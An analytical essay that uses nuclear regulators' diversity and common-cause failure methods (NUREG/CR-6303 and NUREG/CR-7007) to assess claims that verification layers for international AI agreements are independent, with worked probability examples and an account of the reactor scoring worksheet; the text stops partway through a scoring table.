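# Using nuclear regulators' diversity scoring to audit the independence of AI verification layers

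## Common-cause failure and the claim that AI verification layers are independent

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more systems because of one shared event, flaw or condition. It matters wherever safety depends on backups, because the same cause can disable both the first system and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have worked on the problem for more than half a century. In early 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-cause failure, according to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance for staff who review digital control systems.

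Two later reports turned the concern into a procedure. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), which has the report number NUREG/CR-6303, set out a way to find where one cause could disable several of a reactor's safety systems at once. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) added a worksheet that scores how different two systems are.

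The same problem arises in a much newer field, the study of how states could check one another's compliance with rules on artificial intelligence. Researchers there propose several layers of checking, which they describe as largely independent. If they are right, a state that evades one layer is still just as likely to be caught by the others, but the extra layers add very little if all of them share a weakness.

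### Four channels, one program

A reactor protection system monitors a reactor for dangerous conditions and shuts it down when it detects one. The system has several channels, each made up of a sensor, the electronics and software that process the sensor's signal, and a single output that signals when protective action is needed. Suppose a reactor has four identical channels that measure pressure, and it shuts down when any two of them signal that it should. If a sensor drifts in one channel and a circuit board burns out in another, the two working channels can still shut the reactor down. Having more than one system or channel able to do the same job is called redundancy.

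Suppose that all four channels run the same program, and that the program contains an error that appears only when pressure rises unusually fast. The error stays hidden for years until the pressure does rise that fast. All four computers then read nearly the same values at nearly the same moment and reach the faulty instruction, and none of them signals a shutdown. Wyman and Johnson (1997) point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that software reproduces an error exactly in every redundant copy.

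Older hardware also failed from common causes, but seldom all at once, because small variations in manufacture, surroundings and use spread the failures out and made them look like ordinary random breakdowns. There were still some close calls. At the Salem nuclear plant, the reactor trip breakers all had the same unlubricated pivots and the same weak spring, and none of them would open on low voltage. In another case, 76 of the 185 supposedly independent control rods in a boiling-water reactor failed to go fully in. Wyman and Johnson also point out that very good quality control can entrench a common-cause failure by making every item alike.

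Software failures in redundant units lack this helpful scatter in time. The Turkey Point plant in Florida used redundant programmable controllers to connect emergency equipment to its diesel generators in the right order. Each controller tested itself periodically and was supposed to stop the test if a real demand arrived. A bug prevented this, and all the units were in self-test when the demand came. Staff found the problem during a test, so there were no safety consequences.

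Two things have to coincide for this kind of failure: a hidden fault that several systems share, and a trigger that reaches all of them at about the same time. The NRC's NUREG/CR-7007 treats that combination as the main common-cause threat to otherwise high-quality control systems. Testing removes some of the faults, but complex software has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. (Older nuclear documents mostly say "common-mode failure". Strictly, that is the narrower case in which the systems also fail in the same way.)

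### Separation, diversity and statistical independence

One defence is separation, which isolates systems physically, electrically and in their communications so that a fault in one does not spread to another. It protects the four channels against a fire in one cabinet or a short circuit in one power supply. It does not protect them against the faulty program, which was in all four channels from the day they were installed.

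The defence against a shared flaw is diversity. This means building real differences into systems that do the same or overlapping jobs, so that one flaw does not defeat all of them. The example reactor might have a second shutdown system that senses neutron flux where the first senses pressure, uses analogue electronics where the first uses a computer, and comes from a different company. Preckshot sorts such differences into six kinds.

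But systems can be less different than they look. Computers from different manufacturers often contain the same chips, and at the extreme, Preckshot warns, two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from a third company and relabel it. Separate programming teams that work from the same specification inherit its mistakes. The space shuttle, one of Wyman and Johnson's examples, had four main computers and a backup, which was a different machine running different software. All five took their timing from a common clock. Minutes before one launch, a clock synchronisation problem made the four main computers appear to fail, and the launch team called off the launch.

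What everyone would like diversity to deliver is statistical independence, the property that one system's failure does not change the probability that another fails. When two systems A and B have it, the arithmetic is simple:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

This multiplication gives the wrong answer when failures have a common cause. If one channel in the example has just failed because of the program, the next will almost certainly fail too, whatever its record on other days.

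Nuclear engineers often use "independence" to mean separation. The four pressure channels could have separate rooms, cables and power supplies, satisfy every requirement for independence in that sense, and still fail together. Someone who reads that two systems are "independent" needs to find out which property the writer means before multiplying their failure probabilities.

### What AI verification is

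Verification means checking that all parties to an agreement follow its rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on verification, since states want to be able to tell whether others are complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from China, the United States and elsewhere, makes a similar case for the US and Chinese governments. It presents verification as a way to widen the scope for cooperation on shared risks, but cautions that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

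Much of this work concentrates on computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which have few other uses and take up far more space than stored code or data, so inspectors can count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. In its scheme, organisations that own or use such clusters declare the clusters and what they use them for.

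The verifier then has two jobs. The first is to check whether a declared model came from the stated code and data and meets the rules' requirements. The second is to look for undeclared uses, which might be unreported work inside a known data centre or a data centre that nobody has reported. Because a violator needs only one gap, Baker and colleagues treat a verification regime as roughly as strong as its weakest part.

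Proposals draw on a few kinds of verification layer, that is, means of checking that a developer or state follows a rule:

- **Chip features.** Security functions built into an AI chip could produce an attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about what software or workload it is running.
- **Attached monitors.** Separate devices could record the traffic between chips, or their power use, and compare it with the declared work.
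- **Inspections.** Visitors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.
- **Staff reports.** Whistleblower programmes and interviews could bring out what employees know.

The verification options are not equally ready. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes them in plain language in its *Summary* of a longer paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspections could begin almost immediately, given access. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews are less than a year away. Chip features need more work, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key today and use it to fake the chip's location. An attached monitor has a lighter workload than an AI chip and could be easier to secure.

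### The claim of independence

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance through "six largely independent verification approaches with substantial redundancy". One of the six uses chip features, two use attached devices, and three depend on people. They think a full version of any one approach could verify compliance by itself.

They support this claim with a diversity argument. They group mechanisms into layers by their assumptions and trade-offs, so that mechanisms with the same weak point tend to be in the same layer. A chip feature relies on the security of the AI chip, a network monitor on a separate device that both sides have examined, and a whistleblower programme on the difficulty of keeping a large group of people quiet. Defeating the chip's security does not stop an employee from reporting it. Some connections between layers even help the verifier,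 because tampering with chips takes people, any of whom might report it.

Other connections favour the violator. Baker and colleagues note that a state could confine a violation to a small group of well-vetted and closely watched staff, which would weaken whistleblowing and interviews at the same time, and probably much of the intelligence gathering. They also say that the chip and monitor layers can probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The claim that the layers are "largely" independent depends heavily on that qualifier, which nobody has quantified.

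Independence also has a third meaning in this literature, which is that different organisations do the checking. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for the United States and China to carry out "independent verification" based on their own analysis, and counts this as redundancy. This helps when an inspector might be biased or captured. But if both countries relied on signed statements from the same model of chip, a flaw in that chip could mislead both.

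### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose that each of six layers misses a given violation 30% of the time. This figure and the others in the sum are illustrations, not measurements. If the layers are statistically independent, the chance that all six miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.000729

or about 0.07%, one violation in roughly 1,400. Six mediocre layers have become one excellent system.

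Now add a 5% chance that some single cause defeats all six layers together, and leave them independent the rest of the time. The chance of a complete miss becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.000729) = 0.0507

or about 5.1%. That is one violation in twenty, some seventy times more than before. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, and adding layers hardly helps:

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% shared cause |
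|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 5.1% |
| 12 | 0.00005% | 5.0% |

Six layers with the shared cause let through more violations than three layers without it. The top row of the table may trouble an auditor more. Tested separately, each layer would miss 33.5% of violations instead of the 30% the designers had promised, and a modest series of trials could easily fail to detect that gap. The dependence only becomes obvious when the layers are tested together on the same violations.

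A shared cause with a probability of only 0.07% would double the chance of a complete miss. Anyone who quotes the multiplied figure therefore needs to be confident that the probability of a shared cause is well below one in a thousand.

A cause that reached only some of the layers would do less damage. If the 5% event were a tight, loyal team that defeated the three people-based layers but left the three technical ones working as before, the chance of a complete miss would be about 0.2%. That is nearly three times the independent figure, but far less than seventy times. The risk therefore depends heavily on which layers share a weakness, as well as on whether any do.

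### Grading independence by inspection

Auditors cannot yet use the natural test of independence, which is to count how often the layers fail together, because many AI verification technologies do not exist yet. For now, they can do little more than examine the designs to see how the layers differ and what they share. Is that enough to grade a claim of independence?

Nuclear regulators have faced a version of this question. Whole protection systems fail far too rarely to supply useful statistics, and federal regulations require designers to use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical" without specifying an amount. Preckshot wrote NUREG/CR-6303 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to help analysts find out where a design needs diversity. NUREG/CR-7007, by a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with one co-author from the NRC, starts with a design already known to need diversity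 and addresses the question "how much diversity is enough?"

The NRC commissioned and published both reports, but neither is a binding rule. The letters "CR" mean that a contractor wrote the report. According to the NRC's notice in NUREG/CR-7007, legal requirements come only from laws, regulations, licences and orders, and contractors' views are not necessarily those of the Commission. A reactor operator can therefore depart from either report and still comply with the law. An auditor of AI verification can draw on the reports' engineering judgement but can't claim regulatory authority for it.

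Drawing on British research, the Oak Ridge team also acknowledged that nobody can prove mathematically that deliberate diversity makes failures independent, and that nobody could yet measure how much each kind of difference contributes. They regarded the benefit of diversity as clear from qualitative evidence, and based their method on expert judgement and existing practice in reactors, aircraft, railways and chemical plants. An AI auditor can reuse their list of differences, but will find it harder to draw on the decades of practice behind it, because no one has yet run an AI verification regime of this kind.

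## NUREG/CR-6303: finding where one failure could disable several reactor systems

### From one Westinghouse design to a Commission policy

The method in NUREG/CR-6303 grew out of the review of a single reactor design. In the late 1970s Westinghouse proposed a standard plant, RESAR-414, in which one integrated protection system, using programmable digital equipment, would both trip the reactor (shut it down quickly) and start the emergency cooling equipment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Westinghouse Electric Corporation Reference Safety Analysis Report, RESAR-414* (1978) recommended that NRC staff look closely at harmful interactions between the control, shutdown and emergency functions. The NRC gave the design preliminary approval that November. Westinghouse later recorded that the approval was conditional on the company proving the protection system's design.

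The staff published their own assessment, NUREG-0493, in March 1979. By then, according to Preckshot, they had concluded that redundancy dealt with random breakdowns, but that separating systems was only a first step against common-cause failure. Separated systems could still fail together because of shared signals, common design errors, their surroundings or human action.

The staff also required the plant's lines of defence to be separate and diverse enough that a common-cause failure, whatever its origin, would not have unacceptable consequences. They chose this over examining possible causes one at a time, which would have required an unmanageable number of analyses. The approach is attractive for AI verification because nobody can list in advance every way a state might defeat a chip or a monitor.

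NUREG-0493 concerned one product, but its principles applied more generally. An NRC contractor adapted them to General Electric's ABWR design in 1991, and to Westinghouse's AP-600 and General Electric's SBWR in 1993. The manufacturer ABB Combustion Engineering applied them to its own System 80+ in 1992. NUREG/CR-6303 rewrites the 1979 report, drawing on this experience and leaving out the details specific to RESAR-414.

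Meanwhile the NRC was deciding what to require of digital systems in general. *System 80+ Diversity for Digital Instrumentation Systems* (Brinkman, 1992), a letter from ABB Combustion Engineering, reproduces a draft of the NRC staff's policy with the company's proposed changes. The staff believed experts agreed that nobody could quantify the reliability of high-quality safety software, so they wanted a backup that did not depend on a computer. The company thought this could be impractical or impossible and proposed the words "simple, proven" instead.

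In April 1993 the NRC's executive director for operations, Taylor (1993), in *Policy, Technical, and Licensing Issues*, asked the Commission, which heads the agency, to approve the staff's position. The Commission approved a revised version in July. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out four points, which come to this:

1. The applicant must assess the design's diversity and defence in depth, and show that it has dealt adequately with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. (Defence in depth means a series of barriers, all of which must fail before harm occurs.)
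2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure in combination with each event in the plant's accident analysis, and demonstrate adequate diversity for every event.
3. If a postulated failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform the same function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

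None of the four points requires the diverse means to be free of software. The third allows equipment outside the safety system if its quality is good enough for the job.

The Commission also changed how strict the analysis had to be. The staff had recommended treating digital common-cause failure as possible but unlikely, according to *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Benner and Arndt, 2021). The Commission classed it as a "beyond-design-basis" event, one outside the set that a plant's basic design must withstand. Applicants could then calculate the plant's response with realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. The four points have lasted. Current NRC staff guidance still cites the 1993 decision, although the Commission agreed in 2023 to also allow risk-informed approaches, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control* page.

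### Four echelons and three types of failure

The method applies defence in depth to a reactor's instruments by grouping them into four echelons of defence. The control system keeps the reactor in its normal operating range. If it fails, the reactor trip system stops the chain reaction, usually by inserting the control rods. If that fails, the engineered safety features actuation system starts emergency cooling and related equipment, which protects the fuel while operators find another way to shut down. The fourth echelon, monitoring and indication, is the displays and manual controls that operators use. It is the slowest echelon but the most flexible, because people can respond to events that nobody programmed a computer to handle.

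All four echelons depend on sensors, so a careless design could connect several of them to the same faulty sensor. Preckshot asks the analyst to confirm that connections between echelons leave at least two of the four unimpaired. The analyst looks for three types of failure.

Type 1 failures begin inside the instruments. Suppose the control system and the trip system share a water-level sensor that sticks at a high reading. The control system cuts the water supply, and the real level falls. The trip system should respond, but it receives the same false reading, so a single fault has both caused the emergency and disabled the defence against it. The remedy is a way to perform the safety function without relying on the shared signal.

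In a type 2 failure, the protection system has a hidden fault that has no effect until an unrelated event requires the system to act. The program error in the four-channel example is a fault of this type. The fault does serious harm only if the event occurs before someone finds and repairs it.

In a type 3 failure, the sensors that should detect an accident give misleading readings. Accident conditions may have altered the instruments, or events may have happened in an order that nobody foresaw. These failures are unpredictable by definition, so the only general defence is to measure several different physical quantities, in the hope that at least one still shows what is happening.

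### Dividing the system into blocks

The analyst first redraws the protection system as a diagram of connected blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system whose internal failures can credibly be assumed not to spread to other parts, typically a computer, a local network or a programmable controller. It may consist of hardware alone but never software alone, because a program and the machine that runs it can each cause the other to fail.

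Faults spread between blocks by physical and logical routes. Engineers understand the physical routes well, and block them with distance, electrical isolation, shielding and separate power supplies. Logical routes are harder to handle. One computer can disable another by sending data that the second is not prepared for, or by failing to send data that the second needs to continue. Preckshot lists several conditions for containing logical faults. The two sides must share no memory, and communication must run in one direction only. The receiving software must keep working whatever happens on the network, and must check all incoming data before using it.

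Under these conditions, two circuit boards in the same chassis usually count as one block, because each can interfere with the other through their shared connections. An operating system may keep two programs on one computer apart, but that separation is hard to defend if it relies on the operating system's own software being reliable. The same conditions would be demanding for AI verification. If a chip's attestation feature and its workload counter shared memory, an analyst would treat them as a single block, even if the designer had listed them separately.

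Wyman and Johnson explain that large blocks make the analysis simple but much too harsh, because every postulated failure removes a large part of the plant's protection. Very small blocks make the analysis too complex to finish in a reasonable time.

### Failing every copy at once

Next the analyst decides which blocks count as identical. Two blocks qualify, even if they are not exact copies, when the likelihood that one cause will disable both is "not acceptably low". Preckshot adds that the analyst cannot then simply multiply their failure probabilities. The report gives no figure for "acceptably low", but its sample analyses treat two subsystems as diverse if they differ significantly in what they measure, in their timing and in their logic.

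The analyst then takes each set of identical blocks in turn and assumes that they all fail together in every redundant division of the protection system (four in the report's examples). The analyst also assumes that every output of a failed block takes the most harmful credible value. For a block that contains software, that could be almost any value, because only the software connects the outputs to the inputs.

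The analyst relies little on built-in safeguards. If a module must switch on to trip the reactor, the analyst assumes that it stays off. If a system has a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm unless a healthy program keeps resetting it, the analyst assumes that the faulty program also keeps resetting it. Self-diagnostic software catches only the malfunctions its designers anticipated. Blocks further along the chain work correctly but act on any false signals they receive.

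With those blocks disabled, the analyst checks whether the plant stays within limits during each of the 20 or 30 events in its accident analysis. For events expected at least once in a plant's life, such as losing outside power, the radiation dose from any release must not exceed 10% of the limit in federal rules, and the boundary that holds the pressurised coolant must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the full dose limit applies, and both the coolant boundary and the containment building must stay intact.

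The method therefore combines pessimistic assumptions about the electronics with realistic assumptions about the physics of the plant. This combination makes sense for rare failures whose form nobody can predict. But a design with little diversity among its instruments can still pass because the calculated accident is mild.

If a check fails, the applicant can either correct the vulnerability or document why it is acceptable. NUREG/CR-6303 advises analysts to include a failure when in doubt, and to decide what to fix only after the analysis is complete. That order makes it harder to leave out a failure because it would be expensive to fix.

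### One block failure in a sample reactor

An appendix to the method analyses a protection system for a pressurised-water reactor, made up of many small computers. Each computer consists of standard circuit boards that plug into a shared set of connections called a bus. Boards in the same computer can interfere with one another over the bus, but the computers are linked to each other by other means. The analysis therefore treats each computer as a block and assumes that if any board fails, the whole computer fails.

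One of these computers is the Global Trip subsystem, and each redundant division has its own. The copies have the same function and hardware and similar inputs, so they count as identical, and the analyst assumes that they all fail at once.

The next step uses one chart for each event. The upper rows list 23 plant conditions, such as low coolant flow or high neutron flux, and the lower rows list protective actions, such as an automatic reactor trip. Each column stands for one sensor or block that might fail. In the Global Trip column, the analyst writes a zero beside each condition whose signal can no longer get through. The analyst then checks whether any other condition could still cause an automatic reactor trip. None can, so that row also gets a zero, and only the manual trip remains.

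Suppose a reactor loses all forced coolant flow and needs to shut down, but a failure has left no computer able to trip it. A sample summary chart marks a trip vulnerability for nearly all of the 22 events it covers, including this one. The applicant can rely on operators only if the failure doesn't affect their controls and displays, and if they have enough information and time to understand the problem, decide, act, and notice and correct the mistakes they are reasonably likely to make. If the applicant can't show all this, the plant needs another automatic way to trip the reactor, or the applicant needs a very good written justification for not having one.

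Other columns give different results. If the first group of reactor trip computers fails, the reactor in one sample chart still trips on high steam generator level or high neutron flux. If the programmable controllers for the emergency equipment fail, however, neither automatic nor manual starts work. The two routes look separate in the control room, but they share a block because the manual command travels through the same controllers. On its face, this is the situation that the Commission's fourth point forbids.

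These results come from unfinished analyses, and Preckshot cautions against drawing conclusions about the real designs from them. Designers later corrected some of the vulnerabilities, and others appeared only because the design information was incomplete or wrong.

### The six attributes in ranked order

Everything in the example depends on the earlier judgement about which blocks are identical. To guide it, Preckshot divides diversity into six attributes and lists criteria under each of them, starting with the most effective:

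| Attribute | What differs | Criteria, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The approach to the same problem | Technology, such as analogue or digital; approach within one technology; architecture |
| Equipment | The hardware | Different makers of fundamentally different designs; one maker of fundamentally different designs; different makers of the same design; different versions of the same design |
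| Functional | The physical action | Underlying mechanism, such as control rods or boron; purpose, control logic or means of actuation; response time |
| Human | The people | Company; engineering management team; designers, engineers or programmers; testers, installers or certifiers |
| Signal | What the sensors measure | Different quantities through different physical effects; different quantities through the same effect; the same quantity through a separate set of similar sensors |
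| Software | The program | Algorithms, logic and program architecture; timing and order of execution; operating system; programming language |

Under equipment, NUREG/CR-6303 ranks one company making two fundamentally different designs above two companies making the same design, so design counts for more than manufacturer. Under human diversity, a different management team ranks above different programmers, because managers control the resources and culture in which programmers work. Programming language ranks last under software because modern languages offer much the same features and have little effect on a program's logic.

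The criteria are ranked only within each attribute, and the ranking doesn't measure how much stronger the first criterion is than the second. It also doesn't compare attributes with one another, although Wyman and Johnson describe functional and signal diversity as particularly strong. NUREG/CR-7007, the NRC's scoring report, later added numerical weights.

Preckshot offers a few rules of thumb for combining attributes. An analyst would easily accept a digital system with a non-digital backup as diverse. Two digital systems that use different computers from different manufacturers count as diverse if they also have either some functional and signal diversity or some software diversity. If the same developer builds both systems on similar equipment, they would probably need diverse software plus either functional or signal diversity.

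### Differences that may not help

Diverse systems still need to be separated. NUREG/CR-6303 assumes that they will fail together if they are not isolated from each other, because a fault in one can spread to the next. Two different monitors on one power supply both fail when the power goes out, and a list of their differences would not reveal that they share it.

The attributes also overlap. A different processor architecture, which Preckshot regards as a very powerful kind of diversity, forces designers to use different compilers and other support programs, so one choice creates differences under two attributes. Preckshot divides diversity into six attributes only for convenience and does not claim that they are independent. Anyone who later adds up points across the attributes has to decide whether to count such a choice once or twice.

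Some apparent differences between systems give little protection against a shared failure. Suppliers may relabel the same circuit board, as the previous section mentioned, and two quite different computers may run the same program. Two separately written safety programs may share an operating system, and a fault in it could disable both. In older relay systems, engineers claimed diversity for pairing a circuit that trips when it gains power with one that trips when it loses power, but experience showed that this helped less than they had supposed. In a digital system, a designer can create the same difference with a single instruction that reverses a yes-or-no signal.

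Even real diversity can make a system worse. A second team from a company with no experience of reactor protection may be very different from the first, but may still make basic errors that a more experienced team would avoid. NUREG/CR-6303 therefore treats diversity and quality as separate questions. The warning matters for AI verification, where both the first and second suppliers of monitoring devices would probably be new to the work.

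The most serious doubt concerns software. Preckshot acknowledged that programmers who work from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes, citing sparse data from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. A National Research Council committee, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked for advice, was much more skeptical in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). It endorsed the four-point position but rejected later staff guidelines that accepted different vendors as sufficient evidence of diversity. The committee doubted that using different languages, design teams or vendors would be effective when two programs perform the same function.

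The committee gives the example of five mathematics packages that separate groups had developed in different languages and countries. Users asked all five for the integral of √(x + 1/x − 2) from 0 to 1. The answer is 4/3, but four of the packages returned −4/3, even though they would have earned credit under several of the human and software criteria in the table.

The committee also gave a logical reason to doubt that anyone can verify software diversity. Ideally, two programs would behave identically except where one of them is wrong. To confirm that their errors fall in different places, an analyst would have to find the errors, and anyone who could do that would remove them.

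This objection weakens the human and software criteria most. It largely spares functional diversity, because the committee agreed that systems performing different functions are a potentially effective defence. This suggests that an AI auditor should give more credit to a power monitor paired with staff interviews than to two network monitors from rival suppliers.

### What the analyst hands over

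The analysis produces a documented argument. NUREG/CR-6303 suggests an outline that covers the scope, assumptions, design description, vulnerabilities and detailed worksheets. The analyst must support each claim of diversity with arguments or data. The method does not produce a total score, a pass mark or a probability of failure.

The method cannot rank two designs that both pass, and two competent analysts can reach different verdicts on the same pair of blocks. Wyman and Johnson concede that decisions about what is diverse are "not particularly objective". They also report that a poor analysis is much more likely to overrate a system than to underrate a good one, so the method's errors tend to be dangerous.

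A NUREG/CR-6303 analysis lets a reviewer see where its argument is weak. In the pressurised-water example, all the computers ran the same operating system, an apparent common cause of failure. The analysis did not treat it as a separate cause because it assumed that the system was as simple as the vendor said and that different subsystems would make different demands on it. It also states that the assumption fails if the vendor uses a complex multitasking system. A reviewer who doubts the vendor can find that passage and reopen the question, which would be much harder if the judgement were recorded only as part of a score.

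## NUREG/CR-7007: how the diversity score is calculated

A NUREG/CR-6303 analysis can show that a reactor needs a second, different means of protection, but not how different it has to be. Reactor operators faced this problem when they began to replace analogue safety systems with digital ones. According to the NRC, they typically concluded from their analyses that human diversity, which the National Research Council committee had doubted, was the only one of the six attributes they could use without much regulatory uncertainty.

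NRC staff had a similar difficulty. They relied on experience and engineering judgement to decide whether a design was diverse enough, so applicants could not predict the decision. The agency asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a more consistent method, and the laboratory produced two tools. The main text of NUREG/CR-7007 describes three ready-made combinations of differences, which it calls strategies. Appendix A has a worksheet that gives any combination a numerical score, so reviewers can also compare designs that match none of the three strategies.

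Both tools start from a vulnerability that a NUREG/CR-6303 analysis has already found, so an auditor who skips that analysis and begins with the worksheet cannot interpret the score.

### A survey of existing practice

NUREG/CR-7007 bases both tools on what engineers already do. It describes 24 cases in a common format and marks the differences each one used. Ten came from outside the nuclear industry: the space shuttle, the International Space Station, three Airbus models, the Boeing 777, chemical plants, and railways in Austria, Paris and Los Angeles. Nine were nuclear plants in Europe, Asia and Canada. The other five were recommendations, such as a German case study, the findings of a British research programme and a common position of European regulators.

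Practice varied widely. Spacecraft designers relied mostly on careful development and simpler backups. Airbus emphasised different teams and software, while Boeing emphasised different hardware and development tools. France's nuclear safety institute told the team it puts more weight on quality than on diversity. It had considered also running the functionally diverse parts of one protection system on different computers, but decided the extra complexity was not justified.

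All nine nuclear plants used different functions and different signals, a practice engineers had adopted long before digital systems. The NRC report treats these two kinds of diversity as a baseline that newer kinds should add to, not replace.

### Strategies A, B and C

The team sorted the cases by technology, because a difference in technology is easy to see and usually brings other differences with it.

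| Strategy | Main difference | Leading example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Different technologies, such as digital and analogue | Sizewell B, England: a computer-based primary protection system with an analogue secondary system |
| B | Different approaches within one technology | Olkiluoto 3, Finland: a system that runs on microprocessors, with a backup on chips whose circuits engineers configure for the task |
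| C | Different architectures within one approach | Pairs of systems that use different families of microprocessor |

The Sizewell design shows why designers would go as far as strategy A. British regulators set a goal of one failure in ten million demands. Nobody could show by analysis that software met that goal, so the plant needed two lines of protection, with the second covering the more frequent events.

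Each strategy is a full list of differences, and technology is only the first. All three include different design companies, different functions and every kind of signal diversity on the list, as far as the plant allows. A reviewer can accept a design that matches one of the three lists or an approved variant. A design that matches none of these can still pass if the applicant shows that it provides about as much protection.

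### Seven attributes and 25 criteria

The worksheet starts from Preckshot's six attributes, with some changes. Preckshot assumed that the next generation of safety systems would run on computers, but some applicants proposed programmable chips and magnetic logic. NUREG/CR-7007 therefore renames software diversity "logic" diversity. It also renames human diversity "life-cycle" diversity, so that nobody takes it to mean the plant's operators.

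NUREG/CR-7007 also split equipment diversity into equipment manufacturer, which covers who made the hardware and whether the designs differ, and logic processing equipment, which covers the parts that do the computing. The four criteria for logic processing equipment, strongest first, are a different processor architecture, a different version of the same architecture, a different circuit board design and a different data bus.

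The seven attributes have 25 criteria in total. Design, function and signal have three each, and the other four attributes have four each. The user enters an X for each criterion where the designer deliberately chose that difference, which earns intentional credit. The worksheet then adds inherent credit for differences that are assumed to be a necessary result of the choices already marked. For example, if one system is analogue and the other digital, it adds credit for different circuit boards. Both kinds of credit are worth the same number of points.

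### Criterion weights

Two weights determine what a mark is worth. The criterion weight comes from the rank order in NUREG/CR-6303:

criterion weight = (number of criteria − rank + 1) ÷ (sum of the ranks)

In an attribute with three criteria, the ranks add up to 6, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 (0.500, 0.333 and 0.167). With four criteria, the ranks add up to 10, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

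The even steps are an assumption, because Preckshot ranked the criteria without estimating the distances between them. The Oak Ridge team argues that the nuclear industry had used the order for more than a decade without revising it, and that Preckshot never treated two neighbouring criteria as equal. Both points support the order but not the spacing. A first-ranked criterion also gets 0.5 in a list of three but 0.4 in a list of four, only because the lists differ in length. The team accepts this because the worksheet treats every design the same way.

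### Attribute weights

The attribute weight comes from the survey. Before calculating it, the team dropped nine of the 24 cases. It left out the six aircraft and spacecraft because their designers relied on mature development processes, and because limits on size and weight had restricted their options. It left out the Austrian railway, the Dukovany plant in the Czech Republic and a set of international standards because they did not rely on diversity against common-cause failure. For the remaining 15, the team counted how often each attribute's criteria appeared:

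attribute weight = (times used) ÷ (15 × number of criteria that one design can use together)

| Attribute | Times used | Criteria usable together | Attribute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 15 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Signal | 39 | 3 | 0.867 |
| Logic | 44 | 4 | 0.733 |
| Life-cycle | 41 | 4 | 0.683 |
| Logic processing equipment | 29 | 3 | 0.644 |
| Function | 27 | 3 | 0.600 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 15 | 4 | 0.250 |

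Design and equipment manufacturer, in the top and bottom rows, were equally common in the survey, with 15 uses each. Design gets four times the weight because of the assumptions behind the third column. The team assumed that a design can use only one design criterion at a time, which is sensible, since a pair of systems can't both differ in technology and share one. But it also assumed that a design can use all four manufacturer criteria at once. Those include "different manufacturers of the same design" and "same manufacturer of fundamentally different designs", which would be hard to combine in one pair of systems. In the survey tables, each of the 15 cases uses exactly one manufacturer criterion. If the team had assumed only one could be used at a time, as it did for design, the weight for equipment manufacturer would have been 1.000 instead of 0.250.

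The worksheet weights function below logic, which is also surprising given how highly Wyman and Johnson and the National Research Council committee rated functional diversity. All 15 cases used some functional diversity, but seven used only one of the three criteria, which lowers the weight.

### The formula and the pass mark

To score a design, the user adds up the criterion weights that earned credit within each attribute and multiplies the sum by the attribute weight. The seven results, added together and multiplied by 100, make the raw score:

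raw score = 100 × sum over the seven attributes of (attribute weight × sum of credited criterion weights)

A mark for different technologies is worth 50 points before any inherent credit (100 × 1.000 × 0.500). A mark for a different version of the same manufacturer's design is worth 2.5 points (100 × 0.250 × 0.100), a twentieth as much.

The 15 cases in NUREG/CR-7007 had an average raw score of 271, with a spread of plus or minus 64. NUREG/CR-7007 divides a design's raw score by 271 to get the normalized score and proposes 1.0 as the acceptance threshold, so a design passes if it scores at least as well as the average case.

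### The reactor example

Appendix A gives the example of an imaginary pressurised-water reactor whose protection system runs on microprocessors. The operator has found by analysis that the plant might exceed its safety limits if a common-cause failure disabled the system's logic just as a large coolant pipe broke. The operator first scores the existing protection system.

The system has four intentional differences. Two are functional (different underlying mechanisms, and different purposes or control logic). The other two concern signals (different quantities sensed through different physical effects, and different quantities sensed through the same effect). The worksheet also includes one inherent difference, in the programs' algorithms, because different functions need different logic. The raw score is 152 and the normalized score is 0.56, well below the threshold.

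The operator then designs an analogue backup from another manufacturer. The backup shuts the reactor down with a different mechanism and detects the loss of coolant from the level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the coolant's pressure. In the table, the first number in each cell is the sum of the weights of the credited criteria.

| Attribute and weight | Existing protection system | Analogue backup |
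|---|---|---|
| Design, 1.000 | 0 | 0.667 → 0.667 |
| Equipment manufacturer, 0.250 | 0 | 0.400 → 0.100 |
| Logic processing equipment, 0.644 | 0 | 0.700 → 0.451 |
| Function, 0.600 | 0.833 → 0.500 | 1.000 → 0.600 |
| Life-cycle, 0.683 | 0 | 0.700 → 0.478 |
| Signal, 0.867 | 0.833 → 0.722 | 0.500 → 0.434 |
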